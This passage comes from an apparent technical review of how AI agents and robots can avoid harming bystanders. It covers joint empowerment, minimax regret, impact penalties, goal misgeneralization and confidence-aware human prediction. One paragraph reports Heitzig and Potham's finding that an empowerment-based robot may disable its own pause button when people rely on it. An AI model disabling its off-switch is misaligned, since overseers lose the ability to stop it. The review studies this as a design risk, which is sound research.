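The researchers, who expected joint empowerment to fail, tested it on 110 variations of the push-and-pull layout, with the key and the goals in different places. An assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The other four all had the goal in the hallway, where the assistant couldn't push the box in. In the 106 layouts where the bystander was disempowered, joint empowerment raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the other 48%.

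Where the bystander's empowerment rose, it ended up only about 2% above the level with a random assistant. The earlier version of the paper is inconsistent about how often this happened. Its main text gives 52% of layouts, which would be 55 of the 106, while an appendix lists 51 with a rise and 55 in which the bystander was still disempowered. By either count, the assistant improved the bystander's position in about half of the layouts.

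Across the 106 layouts, the user's reward was significantly lower with the joint assistant than with one that served only the user, and the bystander's was significantly higher. In the original push-and-pull layout, the user still did better with the joint assistant than with a random one. In a conference abstract, Yang and colleagues had described extensions of empowerment that help one person without harming another. Joint empowerment comes close to that only if a smaller benefit for the user doesn't count as harm.

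Equal weights may be the reason for some of the cost. Suppose the assistant has three choices, with illustrative values:

| Assistant's choice | User's bits | Bystander's bits | Total, bystander's weight 0 | Weight 0.5 | Weight 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Push the box into the hallway | 1.5 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.65 | 1.8 |
| Step aside | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| Clear the bystander's way first | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 2.8 |

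With no weight on the bystander, the assistant has no reason to prefer stepping aside to pushing the box. Any small weight breaks the tie in the bystander's favour without making the user worse off. The assistant starts to sacrifice the user's options only when the weight passes 0.83. The experiment used the plain sum, so we can't tell from it whether a smaller weight would have been a better compromise. Choosing this weight is the same as choosing the caring coefficient in the considerate objective.

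A plain sum also doesn't depend on who gains and who loses. If the user goes from 2 bits to 4 and the bystander from 2 to 1, the sum rises by 1. Heitzig and Potham's formula favours the weakest, so with $\xi=1$ the aggregate falls from 1 to 0.83. But if the user starts out trapped at 0 bits and rises to 2 while the bystander goes from 2 to 1, the aggregate rises from −0.32 to 0.42, so the robot goes ahead. The formula would let the robot take some options from a bystander to free a trapped person, but not to give more options to someone who is already comfortable.

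Their robot does not put any user first. If it had resources to divide between two people whose power grew in proportion to what they received, it would give each the same amount, whoever owned the robot. That removes the bystander problem by definition, but few people would buy such an assistant. The Disempower-Grid researchers leave open whose interests an assistant should put first.

Joint empowerment also needs a model of every bystander's actions, which the researchers doubt an assistant will have when there are many bystanders. The user counts for less as the number of bystanders grows, as with any fixed weight per person. An assistant can still raise the sum by giving the bystander options that are useless to them. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues proved this weakness of empowerment for a single human and describe their results as the base case for an extension to several people with different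 private goals.

### Assistants with one user

Most assistants built on language models have this structure from the start. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 58 studies in which an assistant organised around one person came to involve others, in *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*. They point out that the standard conversation format has a single role for human input, and that training on people's preferences usually reduces the feedback to one score. The assistant may read a colleague's messages, hear a visitor's voice or act on a shared calendar, and it receives all of this as information for serving its user.

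The harms they describe include exposing stored data to other people who share the assistant, drawing sensitive conclusions about people who have never used it, and mistaking a third party's speech for the user's instructions. A measure based on position would miss all three. If A's assistant works out from the parcel log that E is ill and tells A, E can still walk to every room in the building. A measure based on goals would count the harm only if its list of goals included keeping the illness private.

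The review can't show how often such things happen, because it included only studies with a traceable risk. Chen and colleagues excluded 65 papers at the last stage because they had none. Some of those papers may describe assistants that involved other people without harming them.

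## Planning for the worst case over several bystander models

An agent whose objective counts every bystander may still not know which model of them is right. E may or may not have a badge for Room 2, and the robot may have no reliable probabilities for the two cases. Two decision rules that don't require probabilities suit a penalty on lost options. Under maximin, the robot picks the action with the best worst-case result over the models it considers. Under minimax regret, it compares each action with the best available action under each model, and picks the action whose largest shortfall is smallest.

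### The least favourable value function

The considerate objective averages the others' value functions, weighted by probability. The worst-case version by Alamdari and colleagues uses the lowest value on the list instead, so on arriving in the final state $s'$ the agent receives

$$\alpha_1\,r_1(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\alpha_2\min_{V\in\mathcal{V}:\,P(V)>0}V(s')$$

The probabilities now matter only if they are zero, so a value function with a probability of 0.001 counts as much as one with 0.9. E's left turn towards the copier, which could be enough to send the key to Room 2 under the averaging rule, changes nothing under the worst-case rule. E stops counting only if the probability reaches 0, as it did when E left a badge on a desk. In the 2021 version of the paper, Alamdari and colleagues suggest that the rule may be desirable for avoiding "rare disastrous outcomes."

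The same version has a second formula, for the person who ends up worst off:

$$\alpha_1\,r_1(s,a,s')+\gamma\min_i\;\alpha_i\sum_j P(V_{ij})\,V^{(i)}_j(s')$$

Here the agent averages over the things each person $i$ might want, then considers only the person with the lowest average. The idea comes from a "Rawlsian" welfare function, which measures a society's welfare by that of its worst-off member. The two formulas can lead to different choices. Suppose each mail-room user wants a package on 10% of days and otherwise wants nothing the robot could spoil. At a coefficient of 25, the worst-off user keeps 90% of their value if the key is in Room 1, so Room 1 scores 22.5, the Common Area scores 21, and the robot leaves the key in Room 1. Under the first formula, Room 1 scores 0 because one value function on the list is worth 0 when the key is there, so the robot walks to the Common Area.

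The coefficient $\alpha_i$ is inside the minimum, so a designer who wants to favour E has to check the sign of the values before changing E's coefficient. When values are positive, raising it makes E's term larger, so E's term is less likely to set the minimum. When values are negative, as when each step subtracts a point, raising it makes E's term smaller and protects E more.

In the doll experiment, the averaging rule left the doll close to most of the six agents' entrances. Under the worst-case rule, the best place minimises the distance to the farthest agent. Under the version that gives no credit for improvements, it is best to leave the doll where it was, because moving it would harm agent 6.

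Shortening the farthest agent's walk can make the others walk much farther. In an illustrative corridor, the six entrances are 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 20 steps from one end. With the doll at 2, the six distances add up to 24 steps and the farthest agent walks 18. With the doll at 10, no agent walks more than 10 steps, but the total is 50. The worst-case rule saves one agent 8 steps and adds 34 steps in total for the other five.

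### Regret

Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, study planning when the agent knows only that the true reward function $r$ lies in some set $\mathcal{R}$. The regret of a policy $\pi$ under $r$ is the value it gives up compared with the best policy for that $r$:

$$\text{regret}(\pi,r)=\max_{\pi'}V_r^{\pi'}-V_r^{\pi}$$

The two rules are then

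$$\text{maximin: }\max_\pi\min_{r\in\mathcal{R}}V_r^{\pi}\qquad\qquad\text{minimax regret: }\min_\pi\max_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\text{regret}(\pi,r)$$

If the largest regret of the chosen policy is $\delta$, no other policy could have done better by more than $\delta$, whichever $r$ in the set is true. Regan and Boutilier argue that maximin leads to overly cautious policies because it optimizes for the worst reward function even when no policy does well under that function. A policy has regret under a reward function only when another policy would have done better under it.

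In the mail room example, any user could be the next one. For each user, the robot scores 25 if that user can reach the key, minus the number of extra steps the robot takes.

| Key left in | Next user is A or B | C or D | E | Worst score | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Room 1 | 0 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 24 |
| Room 2 | 24 | 24 | −1 | −1 | 22 |
| Common Area | 21 | 21 | 21 | 21 | 4 |

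The 24 comes from A and B, who could have been served from Room 2. The 22 comes from E. The 4 in the last row is the number of steps the robot would have saved by using Room 1 if it had known that C or D was next. Under both rules, the key goes to the Common Area.

They also do so at much lower caring coefficients than the averaging rule. The robot starts to use the Common Area when the coefficient passes 4 under maximin, 7 under minimax regret and 15 under the averaging rule. If 95 more people like A joined the building, the averaging rule would need a coefficient above 300. The other two thresholds would not change, because duplicate models don't affect a worst case. For the same reason, counting someone three times has no effect on those two thresholds.

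### Bystanders whom nobody can serve

*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) gives a small example of how maximin can go wrong. One plan scores 0 in each of two situations. Another scores 100 in the first situation and −1 in the second. No plan succeeds in the second situation, so the second plan succeeds wherever success is possible. Maximin still rejects it because its worst score is 1 point lower. Minimax regret selects it because its largest regret is 1, compared with 100 for the first plan.

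Averaging fails in their other example. A safe plan scores 75, which counts as success, in each of five situations. Each of five risky plans scores 0 in a different situation and 100 in the other four. The risky plans average 80 if the situations are equally likely, and at least one of them averages 80 or more under any other probabilities. An agent that averages therefore always picks a risky plan, although the safe plan never fails. The safe plan's largest regret is 25, and each risky plan's is 100.

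Dennis and colleagues prove that minimax regret handles such cases correctly under two conditions. One plan must succeed wherever success is possible, and the gap between success and failure scores must be larger than the spread within either set of scores. The mail room meets both conditions. A served user is worth 21 to 25 points and an unserved one −4 to 0, so the gap is 21 and each spread is 4.

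Now suppose the robot's list also contains a false agent who can't enter any of the three places. Its scores for Room 1, Room 2 and the Common Area are 0, −1 and −4, and these become the worst scores. Under maximin the robot leaves the key in Room 1, which locks out A, B and E even though no placement would help the false agent. The false agent's regrets are 0, 1 and 4, so the largest regrets are still 24, 22 and 4, and under minimax regret the robot still leaves the key in the Common Area.

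E can lose protection even if the robot never mistakes a mannequin for a person. A designer who is unsure about E's abilities might, as a precaution, add a model in which E can't use the key at all. That model has the same scores as the false agent, so under maximin, adding it removes E's protection.

Adding a false agent who can enter only Room 1 makes both rules fail. Its scores are 25, −1 and −4, and its regrets are 0, 26 and 29. The largest regrets become 24, 26 and 29, and the worst scores are again 0, −1 and −4, so both rules put the key in Room 1. The theorem no longer applies because no single place serves both E and the false agent.

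### Measuring the worst loss from a baseline

Regret measures how far a robot falls short of the best available outcome, so a robot can have high regret without harming anyone, and may even leave people better off. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) make this objection to much of the theory of misaligned agents in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*. Comparing with the worst case doesn't help much either, because the worst case describes a capable agent that is trying to do harm, while the usual worry is harm as a by-product. Marklund et al. illustrate the difference by comparing people who clear a rainforest with people who set out to torture its animals.

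Their own standard is the baseline value, the value people get if nobody deploys the agent. Anything below it is detrimental. To measure how bad a loss is, they add a second reference point, orthogonal value, which is the value of a course of events unrelated to what people want, such as one in which every state is drawn at random. A broken vase lowers the value slightly below the baseline, while a catastrophe undoes much of what people had built up and lowers it a good part of the way to the orthogonal value.

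Marklund and colleagues define these values for the designer's preferences, but the baseline can also be applied to one bystander at a time. Suppose the key hung in the Common Area before the robot took it. For each user, the robot could calculate the loss relative to that starting point, giving no credit for gains, and add its own extra steps. It could then choose the plan that makes the largest total as small as possible. Neither false agent could reach the key in the Common Area, so neither would lose anything, and the robot ignores them both.

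| Robot's list | Maximin | Minimax regret | Smallest worst loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A to E | Common Area | Common Area | Common Area |
| A to E, and someone who can enter nowhere | Room 1 | Common Area | Common Area |
| A to E, and someone who can enter only Room 1 | Room 1 | Room 1 | Common Area |
| A to D | Room 2 | Room 2 | Room 2 |

The last column depends on where the key started. If the previous user had left it in Room 1, E would have had no access to lose, and the robot could leave the key there under this rule, even with a perfect list. In that case minimax regret protects E, but the worst-loss rule doesn't.

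With E off the list, the robot picks Room 2 under all three rules. Worst-case planning covers only the models in the set, so a robot that uses it can still lock out someone it has never considered. Adding models to the set can help, but the middle rows show that it can also remove protection.

### Choosing at random

So far the robot has had to pick one place. Regan and Boutilier also allow policies that choose at random. For the correct list of users, the best random policy under minimax regret sends the robot to the Common Area on 84% of trips, to Room 2 on 12% and to Room 1 on 4%. The largest regret falls from 4 to 3.48, but E now misses out on 16% of visits. Minimax regret favors this policy because the robot's wasted steps count as regret when C or D is next. Under maximin the robot still goes to the Common Area every time.

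When the list contains the false agent who can enter only Room 1, choosing at random gives E some protection, whereas a fixed choice gave none. Under maximin the robot tosses a coin to choose between Room 1 and the Common Area, and under minimax regret it goes to the Common Area on 36% of trips. The coin toss guarantees an average score of 10.5 whoever is next, which is half the 21 points available when E is next.

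Turner proves that half is the most anyone can guarantee in a much wider range of cases. The theorem uses proportional regret, the share of the attainable value that a policy gives up:

$$\text{PropRegret}(\pi\mid R)=\frac{V_R^{*}-V_R^{\pi}}{V_R^{*}-V_R^{\min}}$$

$V_R^{\min}$ is the value of the worst possible policy, so the best policy has a proportional regret of 0 and the worst has 1. Reversing the sign of every reward swaps the best policy with the worst, and therefore

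$$\text{PropRegret}(\pi\mid -R)=1-\text{PropRegret}(\pi\mid R)$$

For any policy, one of these two numbers must be at least one half. If the set of possible reward functions contains some $R$ and its reverse, no policy can guarantee more than half of the attainable value. This also holds if the reverse is rescaled or shifted by a constant, since neither changes proportional regret. Turner shows that a set contains such a pair whenever the reward of every state can vary freely between two numbers. A designer who wants to assume nothing about bystanders would naturally start with a set like that.

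If one possible bystander wants the corridor door open and another wants it shut just as much, the robot can do no better than satisfy each of them half the time. The theorem does not apply to the correct mail-room list, which contains no such opposites because nobody on it gains when E loses access to the key.

The theorem assumes that the agent can't learn which reward function is the true one. Turner also considers a supervisor who can replace the agent's policy with any other after $t$ steps. If the agent stays where it could get back to its starting state within $k$ steps, its proportional regret is at most

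$$1-\gamma^{\,t+k}$$

With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that is corrected after 10 steps and needs 5 steps to get back loses at most 14%, even if the set contains every reward function. A robot that has put the key in the wrong room can go back for it, but if it has locked the only key inside the mail room, no correction helps. Turner notes that meaningful guarantees are often impossible when the agent has to make an irreversible choice early on.

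Turner introduced proportional regret because ordinary regret depends on the scale of the rewards. If the designer records E's package as worth 250 points instead of 25, a robot using minimax regret goes to the Common Area even with the Room 1 agent on the list. But proportional regret divides by the attainable range, which causes a different problem in the mail room. When C is next, the scores run only from 21 to 25, so 4 wasted steps in the Common Area give a proportional regret of 1, the same as E losing the mail. All three places then have a largest proportional regret of 1, so the rule gives no basis for choosing among them.

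### Questions that reduce regret

An agent can also use regret to decide what to ask. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) describes a robot that has to turn off a switch at the other end of an office. A carpet, some doors and some boxes are along the way, and the robot doesn't know which of them its user would mind it changing. The method has four steps.

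1. The robot sorts the features of the environment into free ones, which it may change, locked ones, which it may not, and unknown ones.
2. It treats every unknown feature as locked and looks for the best plan that never changes a locked feature. This is already a worst-case rule, since it assumes that the user minds everything they haven't mentioned.
3. It finds out which unknown features are worth asking about. With everything unlocked, the best plan crosses the carpet, so the carpet matters. With the carpet locked, the best plan moves a box and opens a door, so those matter too. The robot goes on locking features until no new plans appear. One box and one door never come up, and a shortcut saves it from checking 11 of the 16 combinations of the four features that do.
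4. It may interrupt the user once, with a question about at most $k$ features, and picks the question with the smallest largest regret.

The regret of a question is measured against other questions of the same size. Let $u(Q,F)$ be the value of the best safe plan after the robot has asked about the features in $Q$, if the user in fact doesn't mind changes to the features in $F$. Then

$$\text{largest regret of }Q=\max_{Q',\,F}\big[u(Q',F)-u(Q,F)\big]$$

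Suppose that crossing the carpet takes 6 steps, moving the first box and opening the door takes 8, moving the second box and opening the door takes 9, opening the door alone takes 12, and a route that changes nothing takes 20. The robot may ask about two features.

| Question covers | Worst case for this question | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Carpet and door | The user allows the door and the first box, so the robot takes 12 steps when 8 were possible | 4 |
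| Carpet and first box | The user allows the door and the first box, so the robot takes 20 steps when 8 were possible | 12 |
| Door and first box | The user allows only the carpet, so the robot takes 20 steps when 6 were possible | 14 |

The robot asks about the carpet and the door. A bad question wastes steps but never makes the robot unsafe, because the robot changes only what the user has allowed.

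In 1,500 trials on a 6×6 grid with ten randomly placed carpets, the method always found a question that minimized the largest possible regret. An exhaustive search found equally good questions but took far longer as the questions grew. A simpler method that adds one promising plan's features at a time did about as well on small questions and worse on larger ones. The difference was greatest when the robot could ask about four of the ten features that mattered. When the robot could ask about nearly everything, even random questions were good. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, a follow-up by Zhang, Durfee and Singh, covers the harder case in which the agent starts without a known safe plan and tries to find one, or prove that none exists, with as few questions as possible.

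A method that works for the user doesn't automatically work for bystanders, because the user answers for everyone. A user who has never heard of E may tell the robot it can move the key. The robot then treats the matter as settled and leaves the key in Room 2.

Regan and Boutilier compared regret with maximin in a similar setting. Their agent asks yes-or-no questions about single rewards, such as whether a certain action in a certain state is worth at least 5. On 20 random problems with 50 unknown rewards each, the agent that used regret for both its plans and its questions had a nearly optimal policy after fewer than 50 questions and could prove its policy optimal after fewer than 100. Maximin's policies lost much more value under the true rewards. Because the regret agent's questions were more useful, it also had the better worst-case score for most of the process, even though only maximin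 optimises that score.

The regret agent also skipped unnecessary questions. When it finished, its intervals for the rewards still had 68% of their original total width. In a second test, about dividing computing resources between two servers, it asked about 12% of the 900 rewards, while the corresponding maximin agent asked about 68%. A robot could similarly stop asking about A, B, C and D once the answers no longer affect where it leaves the key.

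The main drawback is computing time. Finding the exact minimax-regret policy was practical only for small problems, while maximin needs much less calculation. Regan and Boutilier's faster approximation came well within 10% of the exact regret on average. In their tests, the true reward always lay within the intervals the agent started with. A reward outside those intervals would break the guarantee, just as a missing bystander does.

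### Training against the worst case

When an agent learns by trial and error, the situations it practises in determine whose losses it notices. Dennis and colleagues train an agent in mazes that a second program designs. If the designer is rewarded whenever the agent does badly, it builds mazes with no way to the goal, which teach the agent nothing. These mazes pose the same problem as the bystander whom nobody can serve. In the researchers' method, PAIRED, a third program also attempts each maze, and the designer's reward is the difference between the two scores. An impossible maze gives no reward because both programs fail, so the designer builds mazes that are hard but solvable. Agents trained this way solved a labyrinth and a large maze that agents trained on random or purely hostile mazes couldn't.

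*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) applies the idea to an alignment problem in which an agent learns a goal that merely coincided with the intended one during training. For example, a mouse rewarded for reaching cheese that is nearly always in the top-left corner may learn to go to the corner. If mazes with the cheese elsewhere are rare enough, a corner-seeking mouse still gets almost the highest possible average reward, so ordinary training may settle on this behavior. Minimax regret rules this out in theory. If a policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of the smallest possible worst-case regret, it also comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best average reward for every mix of situations in the set, however rarely training included the situations that distinguish the two goals.

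A rare bystander poses the same problem as the cheese away from the corner. Suppose E makes 1% of the visits and the robot can see who is coming next, so it could use the Common Area only for E. If it ignores E, it loses 22 points on each of E's visits but only 0.22 per visit on average, which training can easily miss. A program that selects cases with high regret would keep selecting E's visits until the robot learned to use the Common Area for them.

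The experiments support the theory in part. With ordinary training, the mouse ignored the cheese unless about 10% of the mazes had it away from the corner. A more complex game with keys and chests had a similar threshold, and in a third game 1% was enough. Regret-based training worked at 1% in the corner game. The strongest version, which calculated regret exactly, worked in all three games even when only one maze in 100,000 was telling, but it uses a solver written for the game. When the program instead estimated regret from the best score so far, it did worse than ordinary training in the keys-and-chests game, because the agent rarely reached a high score in the telling situations and so the estimate was too low.

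Calculating regret for bystanders is a serious difficulty, because on E's visits the training program needs information about what the robot could have done for E. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume a reliable reward in the rare situations. In an office, that would require someone to record that E went home without a package.

If the original mazes never had the cheese away from the corner, most versions of the training program had no such mazes to replay, and the mouse learned the wrong goal. One variant still succeeded because it could edit mazes in ways that moved the cheese. A mail-room version would have to invent users with new combinations of access. When the robot can see who is next, adding a user who can enter only Room 1 does no harm, because the robot can serve that user and E on different trips. If the robot can't see who is next, adding that user makes it take the key to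 Room 1.

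## Doing less, asking and hedging when the model is in doubt

Maximin and minimax regret protect people only against errors included in the list of models. A designer who distrusts the whole list can have the robot change less, stay ready for later instructions, widen its predictions when they fail, ask people, or act less decisively on its own calculations.

### Counting only losses

The simplest precaution is the version of the considerate objective that gives no credit for improvements. Alamdari and colleagues write its term for other people as

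$$\gamma\,\alpha_2\sum_{V}P(V)\,\min\big(V(s'),V(s_0)\big)$$

where $s_0$ is the starting state. The formula applies the minimum to each value function separately, so an imagined gain for one person can't hide a loss for another. Like the rule that minimises the worst loss, it ignores false agents who had nothing to lose, so if the key started in the Common Area, the three vacuum cleaners no longer draw it to Room 1.

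The term still uses the robot's own $V$, so most errors remain. If the robot thinks everyone can enter every room, it calculates no loss anywhere and leaves the key in Room 1. If E is missing from its model, E still gets no protection.

Noisy estimates also cause an error that the plain average doesn't have. Suppose a change leaves someone exactly as well off as before, at a value of 10, but each of the robot's two estimates is independently 1 too high or 1 too low. A quarter of the time, the estimates are 11 before and 9 after, and the robot counts a loss of 2. When the estimates are 9 before and 11 after, it counts the gain as zero, so on average it counts a false loss of 0.5. Noisier estimates make this false loss larger, so the robot is more reluctant to change anything near people it knows less about.

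A designer can use what would happen if the robot did nothing as the baseline instead of the starting state, but doing nothing can also harm people. Once the robot is holding the only key, doing nothing locks out all five users. Leaving the key in any room is better than that, and a stepwise penalty is zero even for leaving it in Room 1.

People may also depend on the robot's help. Heitzig and Potham analyse a case in which a person has more power while the robot is working than while it is paused, for example 3 bits rather than 1. Their robot usually keeps its pause button working, but it may disable the button if this gap is too large, so people who rely heavily on the robot may find it harder to stop. One remedy they suggest is making the robot assume that it might start acting at random at any time, which gives it a reason not to let people become dependent on it.

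Alamdari and colleagues point out another way doing less can go wrong. Their agent receives the term for other people only when it finishes, so if that term is negative, the agent may prefer never to finish. They prove that this can't happen with the expected-return version if there is no discounting, every step is penalized and the task can be completed. If waiting isn't penalized, the robot could stand in the corridor with the key indefinitely.

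*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) concludes that the baseline, the measure of deviation from it and the strength of the penalty are all difficult to choose in practice.

### Preparing for an objective that arrives later

Attainable utility preservation avoids guessing what people want by keeping the agent able to pursue many arbitrary goals. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, give a reason why this might be the right thing to do. They describe a game in which the agent starts without knowing its true objective, and a human reveals it later. If the objective arrives with probability $p$ at each step, the best way to act until then is to maximise

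$$R'(s)=(1-p)\,\bar R(s)+p\,\mathbb{E}_R\big[V_R^*(s)\big]$$

with a discount factor of $(1-p)\gamma$. Here $\bar R$ is the average of the reward functions that might be the true one, and the last term is how well the agent could do, on average, if it learned the true one now.

The same solution can be written as a penalty on ability lost compared with doing nothing, multiplied by $p/(1-p)$. The sooner the designers expect to correct the agent, the stronger the penalty. The multiplier is 0.11 if they expect to correct it after about 10 steps and 0.01 if they expect to take 100. Turner and colleagues note that they have not derived attainable utility preservation itself from the game, only a penalty that resembles it.

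Turner and colleagues tested attainable utility preservation in two small grids, revealing the objective at step 10 of 20. They drew 1,000 objectives at random and compared the agent's score on each with that of an ordinary agent. In a grid where the direct route pushes a crate into a corner for good, the penalised agent did better on 780 objectives. In a grid where the direct route runs into a pacing human, it did better on only 493, and the median difference was about zero. On the designers' intended objective, reaching the goal without the side effect, it was far ahead in both grids. They don't know why the two grids differ. The crate result is good evidence that keeping options open helps an agent whose instructions change. The grid with a human in it, which is closer to the bystander problem, gives much weaker support.

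This precaution limits errors about what people want but not errors about what they can do, because $V_R^*$ measures what the agent itself could achieve. Measuring the agent's ability instead of theirs is harmless if the agent will be there to take requests. Turner and colleagues compare this to a restaurant that prepares for a range of possible orders before any customer arrives. It doesn't matter which room the key is in if the mail-room robot is on duty all day and E can ask it for the key. But if the robot leaves after its task, its ability to reach Room 1 doesn't help E.

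In the game, the agent's designer reveals the objective. A bystander has no turn to reveal one, so the agent may be ready to serve E perfectly but never receive the request.

### Noticing that a prediction has failed

A robot that watches people can check its model against what they do. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, use the Boltzmann-rational model for this. They treat $\beta$ as a measure of how well the robot's model explains the person at the moment, and update it after every observed action $u$ in state $x$:

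$$b_{t+1}(\beta)=\frac{P(u\mid x;\beta)\,b_t(\beta)}{\sum_{\beta'}P(u\mid x;\beta')\,b_t(\beta')}$$

Here $b_t(\beta)$ is the probability the robot gives to each value of $\beta$ at time $t$. About ten values are enough. Between observations, the robot makes these probabilities slightly more equal, so older evidence counts for less.

To see the effect, suppose a person can step in four directions and the robot considers two settings. If its model is good, the person steps towards the known goal 91% of the time and in each other direction 3% of the time. If its model is useless, each direction has a 25% chance. The robot starts out 90% sure that the model is good. (The figures are illustrative and leave out the fading.)

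| What the robot has seen | Probability that the model is good | Predicted chance of a step to the left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing yet | 90% | 5% |
| One step left | 52% | 14% |
| Two steps left | 11% | 22% |
| Two steps left, then one towards the goal | 32% | 18% |

After the person takes two unexpected steps to their left, the robot leaves much more room on that side, although its model doesn't explain why they are going that way.

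Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and simulated a small drone flying through the same space. They compared their drone, which adjusted $\beta$, with two that kept it fixed, one high and one low. When people walked straight to a known goal, all three did about equally well. When people walked around a coffee spill that wasn't in the drones' model, the adaptive drone almost always kept a safe distance, while both fixed drones came closer and took longer. When people headed for a goal that wasn't on the drones' list, all three kept similar distances, but the adaptive drone was several seconds faster. Adjusting caution therefore worked better than keeping it constant in these tests. However, the walks were recorded, so the people couldn't react to the drone, and there was only one person at a time.

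In *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026) keep a probability for every combination of $\beta$ and goal. Their method makes predictions 125 times a second, and their robot moved safely among several people. The method still needs a list of possible goals, such as the positions of items in a grocery store.

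The robot's confidence in its model falls only when the person's behaviour fits none of the listed goals. E's left turn towards the copier fits "go somewhere else" very well. If the robot starts by giving $\beta=0$ and $\beta=1$ equal probability, the turn raises the probability of $\beta=1$ to 59%, and the probability that E is the next user falls from 0.2 to 0.10. That is below the 0.12 threshold at which the robot stops walking to the Common Area. E was going to make a copy and then fetch a package, so the robot has become more confident in a wrong model.

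Low confidence also has the wrong effect if the designer uses the same $\beta$ to calculate what people can achieve. A low $\beta$ spreads out the predictions of where someone might go, which leads to more caution, but in a value function it means the person often fails, so their options are worth less. A robot that lowered $\beta$ after puzzling behaviour and then chose a menu by Heitzig and Potham's measure would take options away from someone because it didn't understand their behaviour. The designer needs two separate numbers, one for how much to trust the model and one for how well the person plans.

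### Robots that freeze

Wide predictions can cause what Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, named the freezing robot problem. When an environment is complex enough, the planner classifies every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary manoeuvres.

*Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) shows that a robot can freeze even if it knows everyone's path exactly, so better predictions of each person may not be enough. If people walk towards the robot shoulder to shoulder, there is no gap, although they would make one if it kept going. In one illustrated run, the robot hit a wall while trying to get out of people's way. Trautman's remedy is to model how people cooperate with the robot. In 488 runs in a university cafeteria, a planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the best cooperative one. The cooperative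 planner did about as well as human operators at densities close to one person per square metre.

A robot that assumes bystanders will cooperate can be wrong. In *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance*, Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues (2026) had 80 people build block towers in pairs while a robot crossed the same 3.5-metre square. They gave the robot five models of human motion in turn, from ignoring people to a cooperative planner, which assumes that people and the robot share the work of avoiding each other. People did much less of that work than the robot did. At the Michigan site, they didn't cooperate at all on average, and the cooperative planner's predictions were off by 1.51 metres, worse than the 1.44 metres from assuming that everyone stands still. At the Toulouse site, people cooperated a little and the error was 0.95 metres. The Toulouse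 robot was also nine times as heavy, so cooperation was not the only difference between the sites.

Lower prediction error went with lower combined productivity for the people and the robot, and the robot that ignored people beat both cooperative models on that measure. Ignoring people worked because the robot never moved faster than 0.3 metres per second and people could step around it. Stratton and colleagues found that predictions with the same average error could be wrong in very different ways. For example, a robot that underestimates someone's speed may try to pass in front of them and block their path. The average error doesn't show this, just as the total score in the mail room doesn't show E's loss.

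*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) notes that worst-case planning needs no accurate predictions as long as people move within its assumed bounds, but that it is known to cause freezing in dense crowds. *CoCoNav* (Guo, Ni and colleagues, 2026) continually adjusts the safety margin using the robot's own recent prediction errors. Its planner first finds a path that may break the margins slightly, then checks that path and an emergency manoeuvre before the robot moves. *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling* (2025) shows a similar adjustment on a real robot. The margin grew while a person walked in circles around the robot, motion that didn't fit the prediction model, and shrank to almost nothing about three seconds after the model began to fit again.

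Both methods work because the robot soon sees where the person really went. A robot with an option-preservation penalty rarely gets such a check. If it predicts that E could fetch a package, nothing contradicts the prediction unless E tries while the robot is watching. Stopping, which is mostly a nuisance in a crowd, is also a poor default for this kind of penalty, because a robot that stops while holding the only key locks everyone out.

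### Asking people

If the robot can't work out what it is harming, somebody might tell it. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, describe an agent that starts out knowing nothing about its side effects. The agent collects feedback, such as a penalty, a veto or a demonstration, learns to predict the penalty in situations it hasn't seen, and plans again.

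The new plan puts the agent's own task first and limits how much task value the agent can give up, an amount called the slack. If $V^*$ is the most the agent could get from its task, it may choose any plan worth at least $V^*-\delta$, and it picks the one with the smallest side-effect penalty. In the mail room, a slack $\delta$ of 1 to 3 steps lets the robot leave the key in Room 2, but it needs a slack of 4 to reach the Common Area. The user can predict the most they will lose, but the limit stays the same however much is at stake for others. With a slack of 3, the robot would leave the key in Room 2 even if 200 users like E were waiting.

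Feedback could in principle correct any error in the bystander model, including leaving someone out, but what it corrects in practice depends on who gives it. In Saisubramanian and colleagues' framework, the size of the penalty depends on the user's tolerance for side effects, so if the user doesn't mind E missing the mail, the robot won't learn to avoid causing that. The method also covers only side effects that show up immediately after an action, while E finds out about the key hours later.

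Suppose E could complain, but does so after only one in ten failed visits. E makes a fifth of the visits, so 20% of visits fail but the robot hears about only 2%. If it uses 2% as E's probability, which is far below the 12% threshold, it will keep using Room 2. If it also treats silence as satisfaction, each week without a complaint will make it more confident in this wrong estimate.

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) lists further problems with relying on feedback. Feedback is expensive to collect, can arrive late or biased, and burdens people if the agent needs constant supervision. The paper also distinguishes noticing an effect from recognising it as harm. A robot may notice the scratch it made on a wall without knowing that anyone objects to it. Users can miss harm too, as with the emptied source file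 in the coding benchmark.

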